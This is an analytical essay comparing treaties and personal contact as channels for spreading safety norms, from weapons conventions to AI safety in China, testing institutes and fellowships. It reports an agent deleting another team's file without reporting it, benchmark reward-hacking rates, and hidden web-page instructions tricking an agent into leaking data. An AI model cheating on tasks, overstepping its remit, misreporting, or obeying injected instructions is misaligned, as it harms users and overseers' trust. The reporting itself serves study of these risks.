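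The seminars were not a representative survey, and their organizers were campaigning for more education. But the departments that agreed to host them were probably more interested than those that did not, so actual awareness may have been even lower. Later evidence also suggests low awareness. *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024) cites a 2022 survey that used iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering, as a case study. Only 41 percent of respondents understood the term "dual-use", although the competition has its own safety and security program.

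The seminars show that a treaty can be in force for decades without creating a norm among the people whose work it concerns. Such a norm matters most for experiments like the mousepox one, where no government intended a weapon and nobody broke any rule. The seminars do not prove that the convention failed, because its main purpose is to stop governments from building biological weapons, and a scientist who has never heard of it will probably never build one.

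Governments' spending helps to explain the gap. Millett and colleagues examined 311 biological security projects, worth more than $1.6 billion, that members of an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction funded between 2017 and 2022. Over 80 projects trained laboratory staff in safety and security, while only seven mainly taught students or young professionals about misuse. Those seven together cost less than $4 million, under 0.25 percent of the total.

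The convention eventually brought more people into the work. Its members chose codes of conduct for scientists as the topic of their 2005 meetings, and nearly 70 national science academies issued a joint statement on biosecurity for the occasion. The members returned to education in 2008. These meetings had a modest effect by giving scientific organizations a deadline and an audience, but this came three decades late and only after the anthrax letters of 2001 had frightened governments.

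### Scientists who broke the treaty

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own weapons program. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

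The scientific leaders of the Soviet biological weapons program had contact with scientists abroad. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist with an international reputation and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to use genetic engineering for weapons. Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist who had proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox to the World Health Assembly in 1958, chaired a council that guided the secret research. Soviet biologists also attended the Asilomar conference. Contact with foreign colleagues therefore did not stop Soviet scientists from doing this work or reveal it to those colleagues.

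In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, found the explanation plausible in the 1980s and hosted Soviet doctors who presented it to American audiences, which helped the cover story for a time. In 1992 Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team that included Russian scientists. They mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had been downwind of the site on a single day.

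The convention gave other governments little recourse. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The clearest evidence of the Soviet program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute. Foreign travel did expose the program in the end, because he defected during a business trip to France in 1989.

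Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that many in the Soviet program believed the Americans had a secret program too. This may be partly an excuse, but nobody could disprove it to a Soviet scientist, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors in either country. A scientist who wants to keep to a norm needs some assurance that rivals are doing the same, so inspection can strengthen the norm as well as catch people who break it.

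The Soviet case is an imperfect test of experts without enforcement, because the state controlled who travelled, paid well for weapons work and punished disclosure, and some junior staff may not have known what their research was for. It still shows how much the arms control physicists' success depended on what they were asking for. They brought home an argument for a treaty that Soviet leaders came to want and that satellites could check. A biologist who came home convinced that the weapons program was wrong would have had no such support from leaders and no way to make anyone else investigate.

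### How the chemical treaty differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has nearly everything that its biological counterpart lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 500 staff. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and each member must make the ban part of its criminal law.

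Chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention on how to inspect a plant without exposing trade secrets, and some hosted trial inspections. The OPCW, which implements the convention, trains chemists and engineers from poorer countries. Laboratories that analyze samples for it must keep passing tests in which they identify unknown chemicals. Like a trade agreement, the convention also gives countries a commercial reason to join, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. American manufacturers urged the Senate to approve it because they worried that these restrictions would hurt their exports.

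| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| **Routine inspection** | Yes, of civilian nuclear sites | None | Yes, of weapons stocks and chemical plants |
| **Permanent staff** | Inspectors and analysts at the IAEA | A support unit that began with three people in 2006 | About 500 at the OPCW |
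| **Known breaches by members include** | Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Soviet Union | Syria |

The last row shows that inspection does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on people. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

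The treaties also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their design. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because an arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes, while someone can grow a biological weapon from a sample that fits in a pocket, using equipment found in any vaccine factory. Some members also wanted to get rid of their weapons anyway, and the US Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its stock. The comparison supports the view that inspection and professional training help, but three treaties are far too few to show how much.

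### Experts, duties and budgets

The successful treaties followed similar steps. Experts worked out what a ban or limit should cover, as they had with missile defense. Governments turned this into duties and, crucially, budgets. Trained staff carried out the duties, and some of them went on to advise on the next set of rules. The biological convention stalled at the second step. Millett (2011), in *Improving Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, writes that it lagged seriously behind other disarmament treaties because there was no international organization to do the work and each country had to make its own arrangements.

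Kenya shows how even a weak treaty can combine with foreign training to shape national policy. The government set up a national committee on the convention in 2009, and Austin Ochieng Aluoch became its chairman. Aluoch was a chemist with an American doctorate and a certificate in biosecurity education from the University of Bradford, where Dando worked. He led the drafting of Kenya's biosecurity policy, and his foreign training gave him material for it.

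National law can also change practice without much help from a treaty or a course. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, the United States and Britain passed laws on who could handle dangerous microbes and how. Scientists had to learn these rules because their institutions were legally required to follow them. Rappert and colleagues noted in 2006 that quite a few members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no law to implement it. The UN Security Council had told every country in 2004 to adopt such laws, but a country with few specialists may struggle to write one, let alone enforce it.

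Law works best for things an inspector can check, such as a locked freezer or a list of authorized staff. It is much less useful for deciding whether an experiment like the mousepox one is wise, because nobody can list in advance every result that might prove dangerous. Such decisions take judgement, which scientists learn from teachers and colleagues. In 2005 Germany proposed combining law with training, by licensing people to work with dangerous microbes or genetic engineering only after they had been trained in the convention and in assessing risks. When members of the convention discussed education in 2008, the United States called for it to be mandatory in graduate courses. The final report noted only that mandatory components were possible.

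Accreditation can partly fill the gap between law and training. An accredited laboratory must prove its competence repeatedly, and it loses customers or official work if it fails. The OPCW's tests work this way. Accredited laboratories in the African training study reported better practices both before and after the course, though this may only mean that better laboratories seek accreditation. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations now certifies individuals in seven areas of managing biological risks. Such certificates don't require a treaty, but they change little unless an employer or regulator asks for them.

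### Why nobody has compared the channels directly

No study has compared the effects of treaties and personal contact on the same safety practice. Researchers on treaties usually record what governments do, such as starting a weapons program, while evaluators of training record what individuals know or say. The effects of a course may appear within months, while those of a treaty may take decades. Countries that join a treaty often receive training because they have joined, so few countries have one without the other, and researchers cannot assign treaties at random.

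Better data would also not settle how much of an improvement is due to law and how much to training when each makes the other more effective. Suppose 20 percent of laboratories follow some safety practice when they have neither a legal duty nor trained staff, 30 percent when they have only one of the two, and 70 percent when they have both. Law then adds 10 percentage points where staff are untrained and 40 where they are trained. Training likewise adds 10 points without the law and 40 with it. Most of the improvement would therefore be credited to whichever came second.

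Researchers cannot run an experiment on treaties, but they could still measure this interaction. They could take laboratories in countries with and without a biosafety law, offer training to half of each group by lottery, and have independent inspectors visit all of them a year later. If training made a bigger difference in the countries with a law, that would suggest that laws and training work better together. The countries would still differ in wealth and much else, but the lottery would at least give a sound estimate of what training does in each setting.

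Of the three readings of "more through people than through treaties", the one about timing has the most support. Experts usually had the idea first, and at Asilomar they changed practice before any law required it. But the order was sometimes reversed. Taking part in treaty negotiations helped China develop its arms control experts, and the Biological Weapons Convention existed for thirty years before most of the seminars and courses about it.

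The relative effect of treaties and training depends on the behavior in question. The best evidence on whether governments build nuclear weapons indicates that a treaty has a large effect, and no study of personal contact shows anything comparable. The biological convention alone did little to change scientists' daily work, but there is at least some evidence that training helps. It seems that treaties seldom change laboratory practice until trained people introduce them there, and that those people can seldom stop a government that has decided to break the rules.

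The interpretation about cost remains untested. The partnership's $1.6 billion of projects would be an obvious place to start, since the amounts are known and many of the laboratories still exist. Someone would need to visit both the funded laboratories and similar ones that received nothing, and check whether the funded ones work more safely.

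## How AI safety practices have crossed borders

AI safety practices have been crossing borders for only a few years, and no inspectors record who follows them. But people have mostly adopted them in public, through dated statements, pledges and drafts, so researchers can often tell who had an idea first and whom they had met. China is the most useful case because its companies build some of the world's strongest models, its government shares few political values with Washington or London, and no treaty has required it to act on catastrophic risks from AI. If a foreign practice appeared there anyway, the reason could be contact with foreign experts, published text, domestic politics or a company's commercial needs.

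### Scientists who were already worried

In May 2023, Chinese academics and executives joined foreign colleagues in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, a smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford and signed a call for coordinated work on AI safety. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings much like the early Pugwash conferences. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

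*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the Chinese side and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It traces concern among Chinese experts to the late 2010s. In 2021 a government advisory committee led by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called for AI to always remain under human control. Xue later signed two of the first three IDAIS statements. The dialogues therefore seem to have selected people who already agreed.

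Contact probably raised these scientists' standing at home more than it changed their opinions. Singer and colleagues argue that having prominent Chinese names on international statements helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, is one of the main conveners of IDAIS. He told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that humans would be eliminated "if we don't do anything".

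Several of these people had lived abroad. Yao earned two American doctorates and taught at American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Xue has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who led work on AI principles in 2019, studied in Britain. They returned long before AI safety was a field, so they can't have learned its norms as students. Foreign study seems to have given them the English, acquaintances and reputation that made them obvious candidates for invitations many years later. But foreign study wasn't essential. Zeng Yi, who signed the extinction statement and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, earned his doctorate in Beijing.

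### A Chinese institute for foreign meetings

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite criticism at home. China signed the summit's declaration, and Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts soon wanted one as well. In June 2024, several Chinese experts on a Beijing panel with the physicist Max Tegmark were enthusiastic about the idea. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership made an AI safety supervision system one of its goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites that presented them as the institute already.

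The Chinese government avoided choosing between them by supporting a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Singer and colleagues conclude that the association mainly represents China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in international discussions.

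In Johnston's terms, this looks more like mimicking or social influence than persuasion, at least on the government's side. The papers from the launch fit that reading. In the English version, the association wants the world to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it asks for early warning but does not mention thresholds. The association's English name also puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Loose translation could explain the missing thresholds, but foreign readers still get the impression of a firmer commitment than Chinese readers do.

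The association, which Singer and colleagues present as evidence that ideas can spread between political systems without formal international institutions, only partly supports that claim. The Chinese experts kept the idea alive in Beijing for over a year, but governments had supplied the model, through the British and American institutes, and the invitation to Bletchley, which was a meeting of governments.

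Contact also failed to settle the main disagreement between the two sides. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, has warned that releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu Ying, announcing the association in a Hong Kong newspaper, argued that although open models may be easier to misuse, their transparency makes problems easier to find. Fu's argument suits China's AI industry, whose best-known models are open. Bengio has worked on the safety report with several Chinese experts, so the disagreement can't be due to unfamiliarity with his argument.

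The association's influence inside China is uncertain. It hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, described obstacles to turning its ambitions into influence. Geopolitechs predicted, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that a new Chinese-led world AI organization would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy.

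### Three signatures abroad, seventeen at home

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger extra precautions. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the Paris summit nine months later.

Seventeen companies signed China's domestic commitments of December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not signed the Seoul pledge. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry wrote the text, which Singer and colleagues describe as China's own version of the Seoul commitments. Anyone could read the Seoul pledge online, which is enough to explain how the idea reached China.

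Domestic politics explains the number of signatures better. A company may find it as awkward to refuse a pledge from a body close to its own ministry as to sign one at a foreign summit. Dreher and Yu found something similar among national leaders who had studied abroad. These leaders could support their host countries' values more easily than they could support the countries themselves. A local organization willing to rewrite a practice may therefore be more useful for spreading it to China than another foreign pledge.

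Chinese law had also prepared companies for safety testing. Since 2023, it has required providers of generative AI to assess their products before offering them to the public, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content, a goal few foreign safety experts would endorse. Companies therefore already had people who tested models before release, and adding questions about dangerous chemicals to an existing test is much easier than starting a testing team. Some members of CnAISDA now test for both kinds of output.

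Chinese claims about safety are hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for censorship as well as for accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. When a Chinese developer announces more safety testing, outsiders need to know what the tests are for.

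By late 2026, companies appeared to be acting as well as signing commitments. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on hacking by the Kimi models, and DeepSeek's work to stop its agents from gaming their tasks. Concordia AI is well informed but not neutral, since it promotes AI safety in China and wrote the November 2026 guidance with Z.AI.

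In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own testing that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The gap between misuse and loss of control is roughly what would be expected if commercial need drove safety work. A model that helps someone commit a crime can quickly embarrass its developer, whereas few customers or regulators yet ask for evidence that a model will accept human control. But preventing loss of control may also be technically harder.

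### Risk frameworks and the OpenClaw scare

China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The second version covers loss of human control, among other topics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the acknowledgments include influential technical bodies close to the government, as well as universities, Alibaba and Huawei. A speaker quoted by China Daily (2025) said that with this version China was "further aligning with international norms".

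The drafters could have learned about those norms from people or from documents. Zeng Yi was on the expert panel for the first International AI Safety Report. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, helped write it and is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the drafters could have learned the norms without knowing either of them. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a summary from a center at Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared the same month as the report. When a text is free and someone summarizes it within weeks, personal contact can explain very little about who knows its contents, though it may still help explain why officials take them seriously.

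Chinese officials' concern about loss of control of AI rose during 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* had earlier described how a major state-affiliated think tank gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to occur soon. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, was collecting signs that China would cooperate, so it probably chose favorable quotations. But Concordia AI's September newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had also raised the risk.

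Events inside China may have mattered as much as foreign ideas. In early 2026 many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a person's own computer. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joke about the software's lobster mascot, and the phrase passed a million views on one social network. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later TC260 report that proposed eight new standards for agents. TC260 had already made agent safety a priority in its plan for the year, so the scare probably sped up work that was already planned.

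Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives counts of about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. If Concordia AI counted the same way each time, output nearly quadrupled in two years. But AI research as a whole was also growing, so the share devoted to safety may have risen much less. Most of the research groups are at universities, so their papers tell us little about practice in companies.

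### Talks and distrust in 2026

Chinese and American experts still visit each other. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on China's approach to safety. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The visit is an example of safety information flowing from China to the United States.

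In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for the world to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) observes that Beijing published an updated risk framework, TC260's third, at about the same time. Chinese officials were evidently willing to adopt foreign ideas about managing risk, but not a timetable that American companies had designed.

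Some engineers are distrustful too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a small elite, does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share it, and says there is no choice but to join the race. Liu doesn't dismiss the danger of advanced AI, but someone who thinks this way may treat even a good safety practice from Anthropic as a way to hold competitors back.

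China's government also ranks the dangers differently. A Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued in September that Beijing worries most about people using AI to tear society apart. By December, the same columnist, Thorbecke, wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

### The network of institutes

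The government institutes that test AI models have tried to share methods more systematically. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name omits the word "safety", which several governments had come to avoid. China does not belong to the network, whose members in 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

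The members began with joint tests. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, that covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. The tests were meant mainly to find out why competent teams get different scores, rather than to judge the models.

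Testers can report different results for the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report 20 percent. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Both numbers are correct, but a government that compared them without knowing how many attempts each tester allowed would badly misjudge the model. Joint tests reveal such differences.

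The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test, make scores comparable, get a model's best performance and keep records. UK AISI also released an engineering playbook. People outside the network can read such documents or run the shared testing software, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Inspect, without meeting any members.

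Staff exchanges are harder to assess. When the American and British institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanging staff, but neither has published an evaluation of any exchange. The British institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring probably passes on tacit knowledge better than a short visit, though mainly from companies to a government rather than between countries.

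Singapore, a member of the network, may be its most useful link to China. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. American institutions would find this difficult because the US government has put the academy on a trade blacklist. If people do carry the network's methods to Chinese testers, they may well do so through a third country.

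### Treaties, laws and pledges

Governments have also adopted several formal instruments. Most of them either bind few developers of advanced AI or don't bind anyone.

| Instrument | What it requires | China's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nothing specific; governments recognize that AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Political statement |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds | One company signed at first, two more later | Voluntary |
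| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Members protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Has not signed | Needs five ratifications to take effect; had not reached them by the end of 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Covers Chinese models sold in the EU | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, with fines scheduled from August 2026 |
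| US–China AI dialogue (2026) | The governments meet and report incidents to each other | Took part in setting it up | Began in May 2026; wider agreement in September |

The Council of Europe convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it's a weak tool for spreading laboratory practice. It exempts national security, and each member can decide how to apply it to private companies. An engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how to test a model. If it gets enough ratifications, it is likely to mainly affect how governments use AI.

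European law is the strongest of these instruments because foreign companies must follow it to sell in Europe. A developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. None of the first signatories was Chinese. The law can still change Chinese practice without any contact between engineers, but only if European customers matter enough to a company and officials enforce the rules against a model that anyone can download.

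Summit pledges are easy to sign, and they have changed what people discuss more than what they are required to do. The Seoul commitments may have had a real effect by giving the Chinese industry alliance a text to adapt. But nobody checks compliance, and later summits have focused less on catastrophic risk. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

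The United States and China set up official talks in 2026. After a summit in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Shortly before the two presidents met again in November, Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China. At that meeting, in Shenzhen, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Euronews headline from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that the two leaders remained far apart on anything broader.

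Even if both presidents wanted an agreement, they would need people who could carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that responsibility for AI is split among many agencies in both the United States and China. No US institution is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding on their release, let alone for talks with China on reducing risks. An incident channel could also fall short if the officials who answer a call can't judge what the other side is describing. The institutes have experts who could do this, but they don't run the diplomacy in either country.

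### Where AI researchers train and work

Some people in China's leading AI laboratories trained abroad, but fewer than outsiders often assume. This is some evidence against the idea that returnees brought AI safety practices to China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever held a position at an American institution.

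This weakens the returnee explanation for DeepSeek, though not for the whole industry. Researchers who write a company's papers may not be the people who decide when to release a model, and one senior returnee might influence a hundred colleagues. But foreign fellowships alone are unlikely to reach most of the engineers at such a company, who learn from Chinese universities, from one another and from what foreigners publish.

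China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied roughly the top fifth of authors at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, ranked by the selectivity of their papers. The share of this group with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. These figures are four years old, and both shares have probably risen since.

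Many Chinese researchers who moved to the United States have stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. They resemble the emigrants whose patents Kerr studied, and some of them surely advise friends in Beijing or Shenzhen. Nobody seems to have measured whether they also pass on safety practices.

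Governments have made these contacts harder. In 2020 the United States barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it links to the military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year. In September 2025 the United States added a $100,000 fee, initially for 12 months, to new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States.

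Conference organizers have adapted by holding events outside the United States. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems, and the institutes met at a conference in Seoul in 2026. A few days at a conference can help researchers stay in touch but can't replace two years in the same laboratory. If long stays become rarer, Chinese and American researchers will depend more on published text and shared software.

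### Cheating rates in one labor market

AI companies in the United States often hire from one another, and their staff read the same papers and go to the same conferences. If safety practices spread mainly through people, one might expect these companies' models to behave similarly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test released on December 1, 2026, gives a rough check of this. It measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good result by cheating instead of doing its task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

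Gray Swan, a security startup, tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeated each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
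| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two worst models came from American companies. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were also near the bottom, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The developer's nationality therefore predicts the results poorly. So does the labor market, since cheating rates ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent even among Google's own models, whose developers can share an office and a safety policy.

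The range of results among Google's models also shows why the test is weak evidence about norms. Flash is Google's label for its faster and cheaper models, and this one is from an earlier generation than the Gemini 4 models. Engineers at every company may agree that agents shouldn't cheat, yet some lack the time, computing power or technique to prevent it in a particular model. The test covers only one kind of misbehavior, so a model that rarely cheats could still be easy to misuse. Gray Swan, which works in AI security, chose the scenarios.

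The results are good evidence against the optimistic idea that an industry's products will become about equally safe once enough safety-minded people move between its companies. They can't show whether the companies would differ even more if nobody moved. To find out, researchers would have to record when experienced safety staff joined each developer and compare the models it trained before and after, while allowing for selection effects.

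## What AI safety fellowships are known to achieve

Some of the safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are alumni of AI safety fellowships, which pay people to spend a few months on a supervised research project. The best-known fellowships are in Berkeley, London and Washington, and they admit people from many countries. A team at Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, funds these fellowships, along with courses, student groups and conferences. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of its members. The fellowships publish a fair amount about where their alumni work, but very little about whether those alumni handle risks differently because of what they learned.

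### From application to job

MATS, for example, is a research fellowship that runs mainly in Berkeley and London. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, according to its own analysis of its admissions (MATS, 2026). A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then helped score the rest on research skill, technical ability and soft skills. The best 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted.

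Each MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on a project under a mentor, who may work at an AI company, a research nonprofit or a government institute. The program pays a $15,000 stipend, provides $12,000 of computing, and covers housing, meals and travel. It has trained 446 fellows in four years. MATS reports that about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these startups is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception.

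The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, is similar but lasts five months. Constellation pays fellows $8,400 a month, arranges weekly meetings with a senior mentor, supports their visa applications, and helps them find a job afterward. More than 80 percent of the first group now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including the large AI companies and the American and British government institutes.

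GovAI, a London research organization, trains people for policy work. Its three-month fellowships in London and Washington drew 18,000 applications in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows as both 81 and 74. By either count, fewer than one applicant in 200 got in. About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. This is lower than the figures for MATS and Astra partly because GovAI counts more strictly, leaving out graduate study, temporary posts and work in other parts of AI safety.

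An outsider has roughly confirmed the 80 percent figure. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, and found that around 80 percent were still in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of a safety job and presents the result as a rough indication. He also estimated that about 4.5 percent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

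### What short courses report

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches programmers the technical skills for AI safety research. In May and June 2026, 26 people completed it, out of about 570 applicants. ARENA asked all 26 to rate their own skills before and after. Their average rating out of 10 rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken almost ten weeks. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

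Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's five-week course had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before it began. The 23 percent employment rate therefore doesn't show that the course led to jobs. Two other participants had entered a hiring process because of contacts they made during the course, which is better evidence of an effect, though the number is smaller.

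BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, runs online courses that people can take without a visa or leave from work. It reports that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many graduates the figure is based on. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so nobody can know which of their later steps the course caused.

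### Programs outside the main hubs

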